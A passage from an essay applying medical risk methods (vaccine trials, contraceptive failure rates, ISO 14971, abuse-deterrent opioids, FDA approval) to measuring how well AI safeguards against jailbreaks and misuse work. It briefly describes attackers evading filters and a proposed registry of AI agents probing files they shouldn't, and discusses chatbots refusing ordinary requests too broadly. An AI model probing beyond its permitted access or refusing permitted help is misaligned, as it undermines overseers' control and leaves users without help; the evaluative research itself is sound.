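Effectiveness is the same calculation for people outside a trial. *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine* cites a study of mass vaccination that put the Pfizer vaccine's effectiveness against symptomatic illness at 94%, almost the trial result. Against symptomatic illness from the later Omicron variant, two doses were 65.5% effective two to four weeks after the second dose, and 8.8% effective after 25 weeks or more. Protection against hospitalisation lasted longer but also fell. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation*, found that a third dose's effectiveness against admission through emergency care peaked at 82.4% in adults under 65 and fell to 53.6% after 15 weeks.

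In this case, people's immunity faded while the virus changed. A filter's parameters stay the same until the developer changes them, so any loss of protection comes from new attacks or new kinds of user. This makes the loss easier to measure than a vaccine's. A developer could keep a frozen copy of its filter and run it every month on the jailbreaks reported that month. If the frozen copy blocks 98% of January's attacks and 80% of June's, attackers have become much better at evading it in those five months.

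Efficacy figures alone do not establish a safeguard's effectiveness, which also depends on which harmful requests people send and in what proportions. Only the AI company's own records can show that.

### Perfect use and typical use

Contraceptives have two failure rates. The perfect-use rate covers people who use the method correctly every time, and the typical-use rate covers everyone who uses it, including those who forget. The US figures below give the percentage of women who become pregnant within the first year of use.

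| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pill | 0.3% | 7% |
| Male condom | 2% | 13% |
| No method | 85% | 85% |

The contraceptive pill works almost as well as the implant when women take it on schedule, but many don't. The implant needs nothing from its user once a clinician has put it in, so it works as well in typical use as in perfect use.

Typical use, which measures how well a contraceptive works when people sometimes use it incorrectly, is a poor fit for attackers on a chatbot. A woman on the pill wants it to work, but an attacker wants the safeguard to fail, so it makes no sense to say he uses it badly. The idea fits two other groups better.

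Businesses that build products on another developer's model decide whether to switch on the filters, which reasoning setting to pay for and when to update. For them, perfect use would mean having every recommended safeguard switched on and up to date, and typical use would mean whatever they actually do. A developer that hosts its model could measure the failure rate under both, since it can see many of its customers' settings. Safeguards that customers can't switch off resemble the contraceptive implant, so their failure rates under perfect and typical use should be close.

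The other group is people in distress, whose typical use includes very long conversations. Moore and colleagues nearly produced the pair of figures for this group when they tested models on short excerpts and again with a long conversation history included.

Contraceptive failure rates are also given per year, not per use, and it would be good to report AI failure rates the same way. If one conversation in 100 contains a bad answer, someone who has 30 conversations a year has a 26% chance of getting at least one (less if the failures cluster in a few people). Most users would care about the 26%. A contraceptive looks more effective in the later years of a study because the couples most likely to conceive tend to do so early and then leave. Banned attackers drop out of the count in the same way, so a falling failure rate among old accounts doesn't prove that the safeguards have improved.

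### Residual risk in blood transfusion

Blood banks use the words "residual risk" for something narrower than engineers do: the chance that a donation which passed every test still carries a virus. They can rarely count such cases, because there are so few, so they calculate them:

*residual risk per donation = new infections per donor per year × undetectable period in years*

In the early 1990s, about 3.4 in every 100,000 regular US donors caught HIV each year, and the test then in use missed an infection for about its first 22 days. Multiplying 3.4 in 100,000 by 22/365 gives about two undetected infected donations per million. Newer tests detect the virus's genetic material, which cuts the undetectable period to about nine days. At the same infection rate, the risk would be 0.8 per million.

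The calculation suits AI in principle because it estimates an outcome too rare to count from two quantities that are easier to get. If 200 in every million accounts turned to serious misuse each year and monitoring took 30 days to catch each one, about 16 accounts per million would be misusing the chatbot unnoticed at any moment.

AI companies know neither how many new cases of misuse occur nor how long each goes undetected. Blood banks know how many donors become infected because an infected donor who comes back will almost certainly test positive. An account that misuses a chatbot carefully may never be flagged, in which case its undetectable period never ends and it is never counted as a new case. Criminals who used a stolen access key had about three weeks before Anthropic caught them, but the longest periods are missing from the record because those cases were not caught.

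Publicly posted jailbreaks are a better fit, because the dates when each one is posted and fixed can be known. If six appear in a year and each works for ten days, with no overlap, the chatbot is vulnerable to a public jailbreak 16% of the time. A developer could publish that figure now, though it would leave out private jailbreaks.

It would also understate the risk. The transfusion formula assumes that donors don't time their visits to the undetectable period, and blood banks worry that people who give blood to get a free HIV test violate this assumption. Attackers deliberately time their requests, so far more than 16% of the year's harmful requests would arrive on the days when a jailbreak worked.

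### Watching a product after approval

Drugs are still monitored after approval. Manufacturers in the US must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, and *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the agency reviews data on approved drugs every six to 12 months. Like AI companies' threat reports, these reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. But they are good at revealing problems that the trials missed. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of an FDA database of medical device incidents, which revealed that device failures varied by race and led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials. Similarly, an AI developer could test its next release in every language or subject where a safeguard has failed.

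Reporting like this is still unusual for AI. Both the EU's Code of Practice and a US government risk profile call for monitoring after release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for such monitoring. Chatbots probably do no better, since those health tools already have a medical regulator.

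A registry solves the problem of unreported cases by enrolling people before anything has gone wrong. The Framingham Heart Study, for example, began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following AI agents in the same way. It estimates that limiting which files an agent can open might prevent one in four cases of agents probing where they shouldn't, if the agents' "curiosity" causes the probing. The proposal covers what agents do unprompted, not what users obtain from them. A registry of chatbot users would need their consent, and few people who use chatbots for fraud would give it.

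Different studies also need to count the same thing. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) suggests standard fields for recording conversations between experts and AI, which an automated judge fills in. In a small demonstration, the judge gave the same scores on two runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

Researchers can also compare people who happened to get a vaccine with people who didn't. But vaccinated people may be quicker to see a doctor, and so more likely to be diagnosed. The test-negative design studies only people who had symptoms and got tested. *Evaluation of the Real-World Effectiveness of Vaccines against COVID-19* explains that the design's main advantage is controlling for this difference in seeking care. The Omicron figures for two doses come from a study of this kind, with 886,774 Omicron cases and over 1.5 million people who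 had tested negative.

If 400 of 1,000 people who test positive are vaccinated, their odds of vaccination are 400 to 600, or 0.67. If 700 of 1,000 people who test negative are vaccinated, their odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33. The ratio of the first odds to the second is 0.29, so the vaccine is about 71% effective.

A mental health clinic could try this method with chatbots. It would ask patients who had talked to a chatbot before a crisis to share those conversations, and sort them by whether the chatbot gave a dangerous answer. It would then compare the percentage of conversations in each group that took place under a newer safeguard. The method requires two versions of the safeguard to be in use at the same time, and it can't measure the effect on criminals, who don't come to a clinic.

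### A staged rollout of a filter

A developer could get better evidence than any of this by releasing a new filter in stages. It would randomly give half of its accounts the new filter on the first day and leave the rest on the old one for two weeks. An automated grader would search both groups for harmful answers without information about which filter each account had, and people would check what it found. Assigning whole accounts instead of single conversations would prevent an attacker from opening new conversations until one used the old filter.

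If each group has ten million conversations, with 200 harmful answers under the old filter and 80 under the new one, the new filter has an efficacy of 60% relative to the old, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 69%. The developer could also count blocked harmless requests in the same two groups, to measure both kinds of error in one experiment.

The design also avoids the worst problem with real-use figures, which is that nobody knows how many harmful answers a grader misses. A grader that finds only half of them would count 100 without the new filter and 40 with it, and the efficacy would still be 60%. This fails if the grader misses the same kinds of harmful answers as the new filter, so the two should be trained on different data.

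Attackers with accounts in both groups could distort the result by switching to the accounts with the old filter. This would add harmful answers to that group and make the new filter look better than it will once everyone has it. (Vaccine trials can have the opposite bias, since vaccinated people may protect their unvaccinated neighbours.) The comparison also can't last long. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that once the Covid vaccines had emergency authorisation, the placebo groups would get them too, which would end the long-term comparison. A developer with a clearly better filter would likewise have reason to give it to everyone.

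No developer appears to have published a trial like this, though OpenAI has come close. It tested a system that sends sensitive messages to a safer model, and ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said the aim was to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. Staged rollouts are meant for this kind of learning, but the company gave no comparison between people who had the system and people who didn't. OpenAI also reported fewer bad answers after retraining, but it had no control group, so a change in who was using ChatGPT could explain part of the fall.

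OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) comes closest to the discipline of a vaccine trial. It describes a method of replaying old conversations with a new model. For GPT-5.4, the company registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, then checked them against real use. Registering a prediction makes a bad result much harder to explain away. Across the GPT-5 series, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though errors could be roughly ten times larger in the worst cases. However, the method tests a forecast rather than a safeguard, and OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

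### A randomised trial of the help itself

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial on the other half of the problem, which is how much an answer helps somebody who gets one. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them the internet and 77 the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get if a safeguard failed, but it didn't test a safeguard.

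Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Other measures favoured the models. More people with a model kept cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they generally got further through each task before getting stuck. A pooled analysis, added afterwards, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

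Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs. In the original coding, 56 people with the models had chosen the right materials for one of the tasks, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%. Some of the failures also came from wrong advice that the 2026 models no longer give. The trial is therefore a doubtful guide to current models, though novices might still fail at the hands-on work even with better advice.

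The same sort of models made a large difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This resembles a typical-use failure rate, although it rests on participants' own impressions, and some of them had experience in testing models.

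A trial could measure a safeguard directly by adding a third group. One group would have the internet, one an unprotected model and one the same model with its safeguards on. If 10%, 25% and 13% succeed, respectively, the model adds 15 percentage points without safeguards and 3 with them, so the safeguards remove 80% of the added risk. The trial would need about 165 people per group, or nearly 500 in all, to reliably distinguish 13% from 25%. It would need far more if success is as rare as Hong and colleagues found. With rates of 5%, 10% and 6%, each group would need over 700 people.

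METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and says that finding good staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a third group might cost less than it seems. Estimating the risk of an actual attack from results on laboratory tasks would still require judgement. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed a fivefold improvement.

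### Evolving opponents and rare harms

The fact that attackers adapt doesn't rule out measuring AI safeguards with methods from medicine, but it means each estimate soon goes out of date. Adaptation is the most common objection to borrowing these methods, but pathogens evolve too, and vaccine researchers cope by measuring again. US estimates of flu vaccine effectiveness have ranged from 19% in the winter of 2014–15 to 60% in 2010–11, and nobody expects last year's figure to hold.

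The comparison has other limits. A virus mutates at random and spreads from person to person over weeks, which gives health agencies time to react. An attacker studies the filter and can post a working jailbreak to thousands of people in an afternoon. Unlike a virus, an attacker can also use published results, such as a report that shows exactly which language a filter handles worst.

Rarity is a harder obstacle for the worst harms. The Pfizer trial based its efficacy estimate on 170 cases of Covid, but researchers cannot wait for 170 AI-assisted biological attacks. A record with no attacks also proves little. By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. Doctors studying rare outcomes often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, and harmful answers are a surrogate for harm. Surrogates can be misleading.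 In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that patients on those drugs died more often than patients on placebo. A filter that halves harmful answers might prevent much less than half of the harm if the people it blocks move to a weaker chatbot. Harm to people in distress is common enough to count more directly, so these methods suit it best.

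Trials are also slower than model releases. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR suggests running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that every release gets. Flu vaccines are regulated in roughly this way. Regulators let manufacturers change the strains each year without a new trial in tens of thousands of people, because they already know the product and have a laboratory measure that correlates with protection. AI has quick tests, but nobody has shown that they predict outcomes. The biology trial suggests that some don't, because models that beat most experts on biology questions barely helped novices with laboratory work.

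The company that sells an AI system also holds the data on how well its safeguards work. Drug manufacturers likewise run and pay for most of their own trials, but a drug regulator can demand individual patient records and refuse approval without them. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to show. OpenAI's safety policy lists the prevalence of jailbreaks found through monitoring among the evidence the company might use, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit commitment to produce it.

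Outsiders can do some of this measurement. When OpenAI tried its replay method on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. For fairly common kinds of misbehaviour, an independent group could therefore produce estimates within a factor of two or three of the truth without anyone's permission. Only the company can run a staged rollout, because it decides which accounts get the new filter.

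## Can medical rules on acceptable risk be applied to AI?

A developer that knew exactly how often its safeguards fail would still have to decide whether to accept that failure rate. Medical regulators often make that kind of decision. They approve drugs that will kill a few patients, and pumps that nurses will sometimes set wrongly, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. Their rules apply fairly well to the risk that a chatbot hurts its own users, but less well to the risk that it helps someone hurt a stranger.

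### A medical device standard, step by step

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers software as well as hardware (ISO, 2019). It does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers have to set their own criteria, much as the EU's AI Act leaves the judgment to developers.

Suppose a developer applied the standard to a chatbot that gets 100,000 questions a year about medication overdoses. This figure is invented.

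1. The developer sets its criterion before testing. It will accept at most three serious injuries a year.
2. It lists the intended uses and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Trevino quotes the standard as defining much as ISO/IEC do for other products. About 3,000 questions concern someone who has just swallowed too much by accident, and 2,000 come from people thinking of suicide.
3. It estimates the risk. If 1% of those 2,000 people come to serious harm because of the answer, that is 20 injuries a year.
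4. It tries to remove the hazard by design, for instance by leaving dangerous amounts out of every answer. It decides against this because nurses need the figures.
5. It adds a protective measure, a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful answers. Two injuries a year remain.
6. It adds a warning, but assumes no reduction from it, because somebody in a crisis may ignore a warning.
7. It checks whether the measures create new risks. The filter also blocks 20% of the 3,000 urgent questions. If one refusal in 200 delays treatment long enough to cause a serious injury, that adds three injuries a year, for a total of five. The developer therefore replaces the refusal with a poison centre's phone number, which prevents nine in ten of these extra injuries. The total falls to 2.3.
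8. It compares the total with its criterion and finds it acceptable. If the total were above three and no further reduction were practicable, the developer could still go ahead by showing that the benefits outweigh the risk.
9. It judges all the product's risks together, tells users about the significant ones that remain, and keeps collecting data after release.

SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019* explains that makers judge a device's risks together in case several small ones add up to a large one.

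The check for new risks would probably change AI developers' practice the most, because it requires them to count a wrongly refused question as a possible injury, in the same unit as a miss. In the example, the filter's wrong refusals at first led to more injuries than its misses did. A developer that tracked only its miss rate would not have noticed this.

Weighing the benefits is harder. ISO 14971 defines benefit as a good effect on a person's health, on the care of patients or on public health. A general chatbot also writes software and helps with homework, and the standard doesn't cover how to weigh those benefits against injuries.

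### Opioids made harder to abuse

The closest medical precedent for a misuse filter is the abuse-deterrent opioid, a painkiller designed to be hard to crush, snort or inject. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages drugmakers to develop these drugs but doesn't consider them "abuse-proof", according to Healthcare Packaging. Some potential for abuse is unavoidable because the pill must still deliver the opioid to the patient, according to Pharma Now. A chatbot that teaches chemistry has the same problem, because the knowledge it must give students can also be misused.

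The FDA's (2015) guidance on these drugs relies on four categories of evidence. In most cases the FDA wants all three kinds of study that a maker can do before approval.

| Category of evidence | What it involves for an opioid | Nearest equivalent for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manipulation | Chemists try to crush the pill or extract the drug | Red-teamers attack the filter |
| Pharmacokinetics | Researchers measure how fast the drug from a tampered pill reaches the blood | Graders measure how much useful detail a jailbroken answer contains |
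| Clinical abuse potential | Experienced recreational users rate how much they like the tampered drug | Volunteers attempt a task with the jailbroken answers |
| Data after launch | Researchers track abuse and overdoses | The developer tracks misuse and harm |

An opioid that passes the early tests can carry a label describing its abuse-deterrent properties, and its maker must then study its effects in real use. Pink Sheet's *FDA Opioid Guidance Is Silent On Generics* reports that the draft guidance allowed the FDA to revise a label if users defeated the technology. AI developers make claims about their safeguards without any such condition.

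The best-known case is OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Each tablet released oxycodone over 12 hours, and people who misused it crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced it with a tablet that is hard to crush and turns into a gel in water. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet at the same time, so researchers could compare drug use before and after the change.

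Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed over 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug of abuse fell from 35.6% to 12.8% within 21 months of the new tablet's release. The researchers also interviewed 103 people in more depth. About a quarter had found a way to get around the new tablet's abuse deterrent, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

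Economists then looked for the same shift in death records. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose much faster in the states with more misuse, starting soon after the change. An early version of the paper attributed as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths to the new tablet. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated that each death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

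Other researchers doubted that the tablet mattered so much. *Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use* (Compton, Jones and Baldwin, 2016) found that heroin use had mostly started rising before prescription policies changed, and suggested that cheap, pure and easily available heroin was a likelier main cause. Florida was also closing clinics that sold opioids freely around the same time. The comparison between states answers part of this objection, because a national fall in heroin prices wouldn't by itself have the largest effect where OxyContin misuse had been common. But dealers may have expanded into those states for other reasons. I find it convincing that the new tablet pushed many people towards heroin, but I find the 80% figure much less convincing.

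In September 2020 the FDA asked outside advisers to review a decade of evidence, including studies it had required from Purdue. Most accepted that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but most did not accept that it had reduced overdoses. OxyContin still carries its abuse-deterrent label, as do three other branded opioids.

The agency decided differently about Opana ER, another opioid that its maker, Endo, had redesigned to resist crushing. Users moved from snorting it to injecting it, and doctors linked injecting it to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug. This was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse.

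### What the opioid case means for filters

Purdue could truthfully report that abuse of OxyContin had fallen even though opioid deaths overall had not. An AI developer that counts only misuse of its own chatbot could similarly overlook harm that continues elsewhere, since refused users can turn to other models. To judge whether a filter reduces harm, a regulator has to look at what refused users do next.

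However, attackers usually don't become more dangerous when a chatbot refuses them. Heroin was riskier than the OxyContin it replaced, but a fraudster who leaves a strong chatbot usually ends up with a weaker one. Many people who misused OxyContin were dependent on opioids and would have suffered withdrawal without a substitute, while few criminals need a chatbot that badly. The comparison fits vulnerable users better, because a distressed person whom one chatbot turns away may move to an app with no safeguards or crisis line.

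Another medical precedent, however, supports safeguards that block only some routes to harm. Britain replaced its poisonous household gas with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s. Clarke and Mayhew's *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, although they were rising in most other European countries. Many people who lost access to one method evidently did not switch to another. This is a good reason for a chatbot to withhold details of suicide methods even if a search engine would provide them.

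### Harm reduction

Harm reduction means making a dangerous behaviour less harmful without requiring people to stop first. Clinics give clean needles to people who inject drugs and prescribe methadone in place of heroin. *Opiate substitution treatment for the prevention of HIV infection in people who inject drugs* (MacArthur et al., 2012) pooled studies and found that treatment with substitutes such as methadone was associated with a 54% lower risk of HIV infection.

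Applied to chatbots, the approach favours answering when a person will take the risk anyway and the answer reduces it. If someone says he will take two drugs at a party tonight, a refusal leaves him to guess how dangerous the combination is. A better answer would warn him that it can stop his breathing, tell him not to take them when he is alone and explain how to get naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

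A request for a lethal dose is different because answering it increases the danger. Harm reduction is still a reason to continue the conversation. The chatbot can withhold the amount, ask whether the person is safe and help them contact someone for support.

Reviews of needle exchanges generally haven't found that they increase drug use, although critics say harm reduction encourages dangerous behaviour. There is no comparable evidence for chatbots. A clinic worker can see that a client is drowsy and hand over naloxone, whereas a chatbot has only the person's messages, which may be untrue. If Sam Nelson's parents are right that OpenAI removed programming that would have ended his conversations about drugs, a chatbot that keeps talking can be worse than one that refuses. Harm reduction by chatbot therefore requires reliable safety advice even in long conversations, where safeguards tend to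 weaken.

### Many people at small risk

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist, argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. For example, the risk of Down's syndrome is much higher for babies of older mothers, but in his data mothers under 30 had about half of all affected babies because they had most of the births. Mothers aged 40 or over had only 13%.

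Suppose, for illustration, that each year bad answers seriously harm one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, and one in two million of the 800 million or so others. That gives 120 cases in the first group and about 400 in the second. A perfect safeguard for only the first group would prevent less than a quarter of the total harm, while halving the risk for everyone else would prevent about 200 cases.

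Rose's argument therefore supports improving ordinary answers for everyone rather than refusing more often. For instance, the chatbot could flatter people less and mention emergency help whenever a dangerous dose comes up. A broad refusal would withhold help from hundreds of millions of people to protect a few hundred, while a better answer would add a few seconds of reading for most users.

The argument depends on how the risk is distributed. For biological weapons, nearly all the danger comes from a few people, so it makes more sense to focus on identifying them and restricting a narrow set of requests. Nobody has measured a risk as small as one in two million for ordinary chatbot users, so it is still unknown whether suicide risk is concentrated in a few people or spread across many.

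### Where medical rules already reach AI

The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. On 6 November 2025 its digital health advisers met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The committee instead considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who has refused therapy.

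According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought an AI therapy device could bring therapy to people in rural and poorly served areas. They worried that it would invent information or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a doctor to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse, and they suggested a button in the app for reaching emergency help. They also said that trials should count false negatives (misses) as well as injuries, and that the label should state plainly that the therapist is not human.

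The advisers were more comfortable with using the device for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators before it was sold without a prescription, and large, well-controlled trials before children used it. The acceptable risk therefore depended on who would use the device and whether a doctor was involved.

In August 2026 the agency followed up with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's grid, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires. It also raises questions that apply to any chatbot. One is how to weigh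 sending too few people to urgent care against sending too many (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Another is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice less directive (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Under ISO 14971, a disclaimer would be the weakest kind of protection.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice matters because a device could do worse than the panel and still do better than the care most patients get. Neither comparison fits someone who has no therapist, whose alternative to the device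 is no treatment.

A pilot programme already makes a similar trade-off. According to MedTech Dive, it lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. Patients bear the risk while the agency learns how large it is. That seems defensible for mild problems, but much less so if a suicide could be the first evidence of a fault.

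None of this is a rule yet. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the comment period closed on 19 October. The agency received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part grid but warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI.

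General chatbots remain outside the agency's remit, although MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using one for mental health. A therapy app with 10,000 patients may need trials, while a general chatbot that talks to over a million people a week about suicide does not, because its maker doesn't market it as treatment. Risk analysis under ISO 14971 starts from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But whether a product legally counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends, so the largest group of people at risk gets the least medical oversight.

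### Harm to strangers, and harm that nobody can test

A patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit from it and can refuse it, whereas a victim of AI-assisted fraud neither benefits from the risk nor chooses it. If a chatbot saves 100 million people some time and contributes to ten murders, its total benefits may outweigh its harms, but none of the ten victims agreed to the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive responds to a similar problem by setting a stricter limit on risk to the public than on risk to workers.

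Drug regulators do sometimes count harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the opioid Opana ER, it gave more weight to the harm from abuse than to the benefit for patients who took the drug as prescribed. In 2017 the US National Academies urged the agency to consider these wider effects in all its opioid decisions. In the Opana case, officials could count infections and overdoses and compare them with what patients would lose by switching to other painkillers, but nobody has comparable figures for most AI misuse.

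Catastrophic harms are even harder to study, because researchers can't run a trial in which some people carry out a biological attack. Medicine partly addresses a similar problem with the Animal Rule of 2002, which lets the FDA approve certain drugs based on animal studies when human trials of their benefit would be unethical or impractical. The agency approved tecovirimat for smallpox under this rule in 2018, after researchers tested its effectiveness in infected animals and its safety in 359 healthy people.

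The rule works because scientists understand how smallpox kills and how the drug stops the virus from spreading in the body. AI developers' substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials, lack that scientific basis, so they provide better evidence that a model is too dangerous to release than that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Approval before sale

Since 1962, US drug makers have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Congress passed the law requiring this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators should take a similar approach to the most capable AI models, with approval at several stages and the burden of proof on developers. *Certified Safe* also supports seriously considering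 such a system, but argues that governments should build the necessary capacity first.

The main argument for requiring approval is that companies have a strong reason to produce evidence if they can't sell the product without it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites drug trials as a model of independent verification, although drug makers run most of those trials themselves.

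Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* Carpenter is a leading authority on the FDA's history. They see four weak points in the comparison. An AI model is harder to define as a product than a pill. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, which may also spread far beyond the user. And many companies may share responsibility, for instance when one trains a model and another builds an app on it. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators should first learn from other AI rules and better tests, but they don't rule out approval.

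Requiring approval also has drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Officials get more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a useful one, so they tend to be too cautious. An AI regulator would have the same reason to prefer false alarms to misses.

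The US government moved towards this model and then away from it in 2026. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a planned order to the FDA, but President Trump postponed it, saying it might have been a "blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed in June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before a wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that participation is voluntary and the order creates no licensing requirement. It also quotes Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, who fears that officials could use such powers against companies they dislike.

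In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the resulting framework a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. By contrast, the FDA publishes its evidence standards and the reasons for its approvals, so others can challenge its judgments about acceptable risk.

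A regulator could also borrow a narrower rule from the opioid case. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA expects a generic version of an abuse-deterrent opioid to be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original, partly to avoid shifting abuse to more dangerous routes. The FDA also warned that people who abuse opioids might seek out a generic that was easier to abuse. An AI regulator could similarly require each new model to resist misuse at least as well as a reference model of similar ability. Comparing two sets of safeguards is much easier than estimating deaths. But the rule would accept whatever risk the reference model leaves, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters couldn't comply for long, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.
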